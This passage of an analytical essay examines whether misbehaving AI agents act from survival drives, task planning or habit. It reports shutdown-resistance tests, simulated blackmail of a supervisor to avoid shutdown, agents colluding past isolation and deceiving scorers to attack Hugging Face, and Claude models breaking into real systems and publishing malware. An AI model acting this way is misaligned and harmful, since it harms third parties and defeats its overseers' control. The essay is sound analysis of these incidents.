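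Planning is also hard to distinguish from habit here. A model might pursue a high score as a goal, or it might push through obstacles out of a habit that no longer depends on any score. If told truthfully that nobody would score the task, a model pursuing a score should stop trying to prevent the shutdown, while a model acting from habit should keep trying.

Thorstad points out that little was at stake in the experiments. Finishing a list of maths problems harms nobody, so the experiments do not show what a model would do if staying on would cause a catastrophe. He also notes that most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

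### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments gave models a more harmful way to avoid shutdown. In the best-known one, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail.

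The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, wrote that a conflict between the model's goal and the developers' goals was enough to make models misbehave, and so was a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes his post.

If a conflict of goals can lead a model to blackmail without any threat to the model, a wish to survive cannot be the whole explanation. Planning for the assigned goal could explain this blackmail. But such planning does not explain blackmail when the only trigger is a threat of replacement, at least if the replacement would pursue the same goal equally well. In that case the model either wants to continue for some other reason or is doing what threatened computers do in stories.

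Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. Lynch had tried hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail, and the researchers had deliberately left the model without a reasonable compromise. A model could recognise such a situation as a thought experiment designed to make blackmail attractive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour.

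Researchers involved in the experiments agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic and did not show how often models would do such things in practice. They replied that a model should not blackmail anyone even in such a situation. This is a reasonable standard for a safe model, but the scenarios' lack of realism still matters for explaining the behaviour. Schlatter and colleagues note that models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test, which counts against the idea that they were only playing along. However, what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

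### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, later considered whether the company had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or left a gap in Claude's safety training. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations, with no examples of the model acting as an agent with tools. The model responded to the emails as if they were the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved as its pretraining text suggested an AI would.

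Several results support this explanation. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them about blackmail, and the model misbehaved less. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Later reinforcement learning did not undo these gains, and alignment continued to improve, so the rewards used in reinforcement learning are less likely to have caused the misbehaviour.

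Sabotage is no more useful to a model with a new name, so planning alone would not predict the difference. The effect of the stories is less decisive, because they may have changed which story the model was acting out or made a planning model more averse to harming people.

Direct training against the behaviour worked less well at first. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined a similar temptation, but the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice.

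Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test, according to The Next Web (2026). A zero score does not show that the underlying problem is gone. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer failures in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

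The Next Web also remarks that it makes no difference to the victim whether a blackmailing model was only playing a part. The harm is the same, but the distinction matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that was following a story should become safer when the story changes, while one that was planning towards a goal can be expected to look for another way to reach its goal.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

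The objection that the scenarios are contrived applies less to the 2026 incidents, because the agents attacked real systems. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

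METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark would score them. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting those answers.

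METR had an AI system examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
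| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents were looking mainly for information about the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly for solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Some agents clearly considered whether their methods served their goals. One had prepared a way to learn more about the scorer but abandoned it minutes before submitting its answer. It estimated that the plan would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent. Another agent, which had coordinated hundreds of others, seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found nothing there that could change its task, although the record of its run ends soon afterwards.

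Unclear instructions explain much less here than in the shutdown experiments. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and it found none that had concluded the attack was intended as part of the task. One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human.

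Habit and imitation of other agents probably also contributed. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours joined in, and one of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI, agents had used similar message boards during training since May. If this helped them earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit, but METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose.

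The agents' behaviour is hard to reconcile with a general survival drive. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or ruin their chance of success, so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to end its run with a very large budget left because it thought its attempt had probably already failed. Bostrom's version of the argument can accommodate this, since he expected copyable software to care less about any one copy than about its goals. But these agents had different tasks, and the ones that sacrificed themselves were often helping others succeed at theirs.

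Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate. They could not question the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read roughly 1,300 very long records, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the tests. The investigators found that agents often tried to deceive automated checks but rarely reasoned about deceiving people, though they could not rule out stronger examples that their searches had missed.

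### The break-ins by Claude models

In September, Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on those statements.

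To check, Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence shown to the models and reran them from chosen points in the original records. This comes closer to testing causes than reading the models' explanations does, and the models responded differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A misunderstanding about permission therefore explains a good part of what it did, although a more careful agent would have checked.

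Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Being in the middle of a task seems to have biased the model towards whatever conclusion let it continue.

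An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its surroundings were real. But when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic says the models pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts to conceal what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

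Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly strengthening it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

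### Access for the task, or power that lasts

Together, the break-ins support the narrow form of instrumental convergence described in the discussion of DeepMind's results. Agents with different tasks took similar things, such as login details and control of other computers, because they expected these to help with their tasks. This form requires planning over hours or days, but no goal that outlasts the task.

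In one small example, Mythos 5 needed an email address during an exercise. Getting one required a phone number, which cost money, so the model tried to use payment accounts and looked for cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to get money, and resource acquisition is on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals. But when it failed to get any, it found a free email service and continued the exercise. A model seeking money for its general usefulness would have had reason to keep looking.

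The Hugging Face agents came closer to seeking general power. Two-thirds of the sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or login details, and some agents sought capabilities that could help many others. They also left notes for successors and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, though METR does not know whether or how they used it. Most of this behaviour still served the shared aim of passing the benchmark. Neither investigation found agents that set out to keep power after their tasks ended.

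That absence is only moderate evidence that the agents had no such aim. Their runs ended when their budgets ran out or someone stopped them, so few had much opportunity to use power later. METR also examined less than three weeks of activity, and nearly all of its records came from the final week. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had good reason to take access that might rescue a failing task, and may have had little chance of gaining anything more.

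Rerunning recorded incidents could provide a better test. Researchers could return an agent to the moment before it takes a password and add convincing evidence that its task is finished and its score is final. An agent that was planning only for the task should then leave the password alone. An agent would show signs of a lasting goal if it took the password and stored it where a later copy could find it, but only when the password would still work after the current run ended. To rule out the other explanations, the instructions would have to clearly forbid this behaviour, and the situation would have to be ordinary enough not to resemble a story about a rebellious machine.
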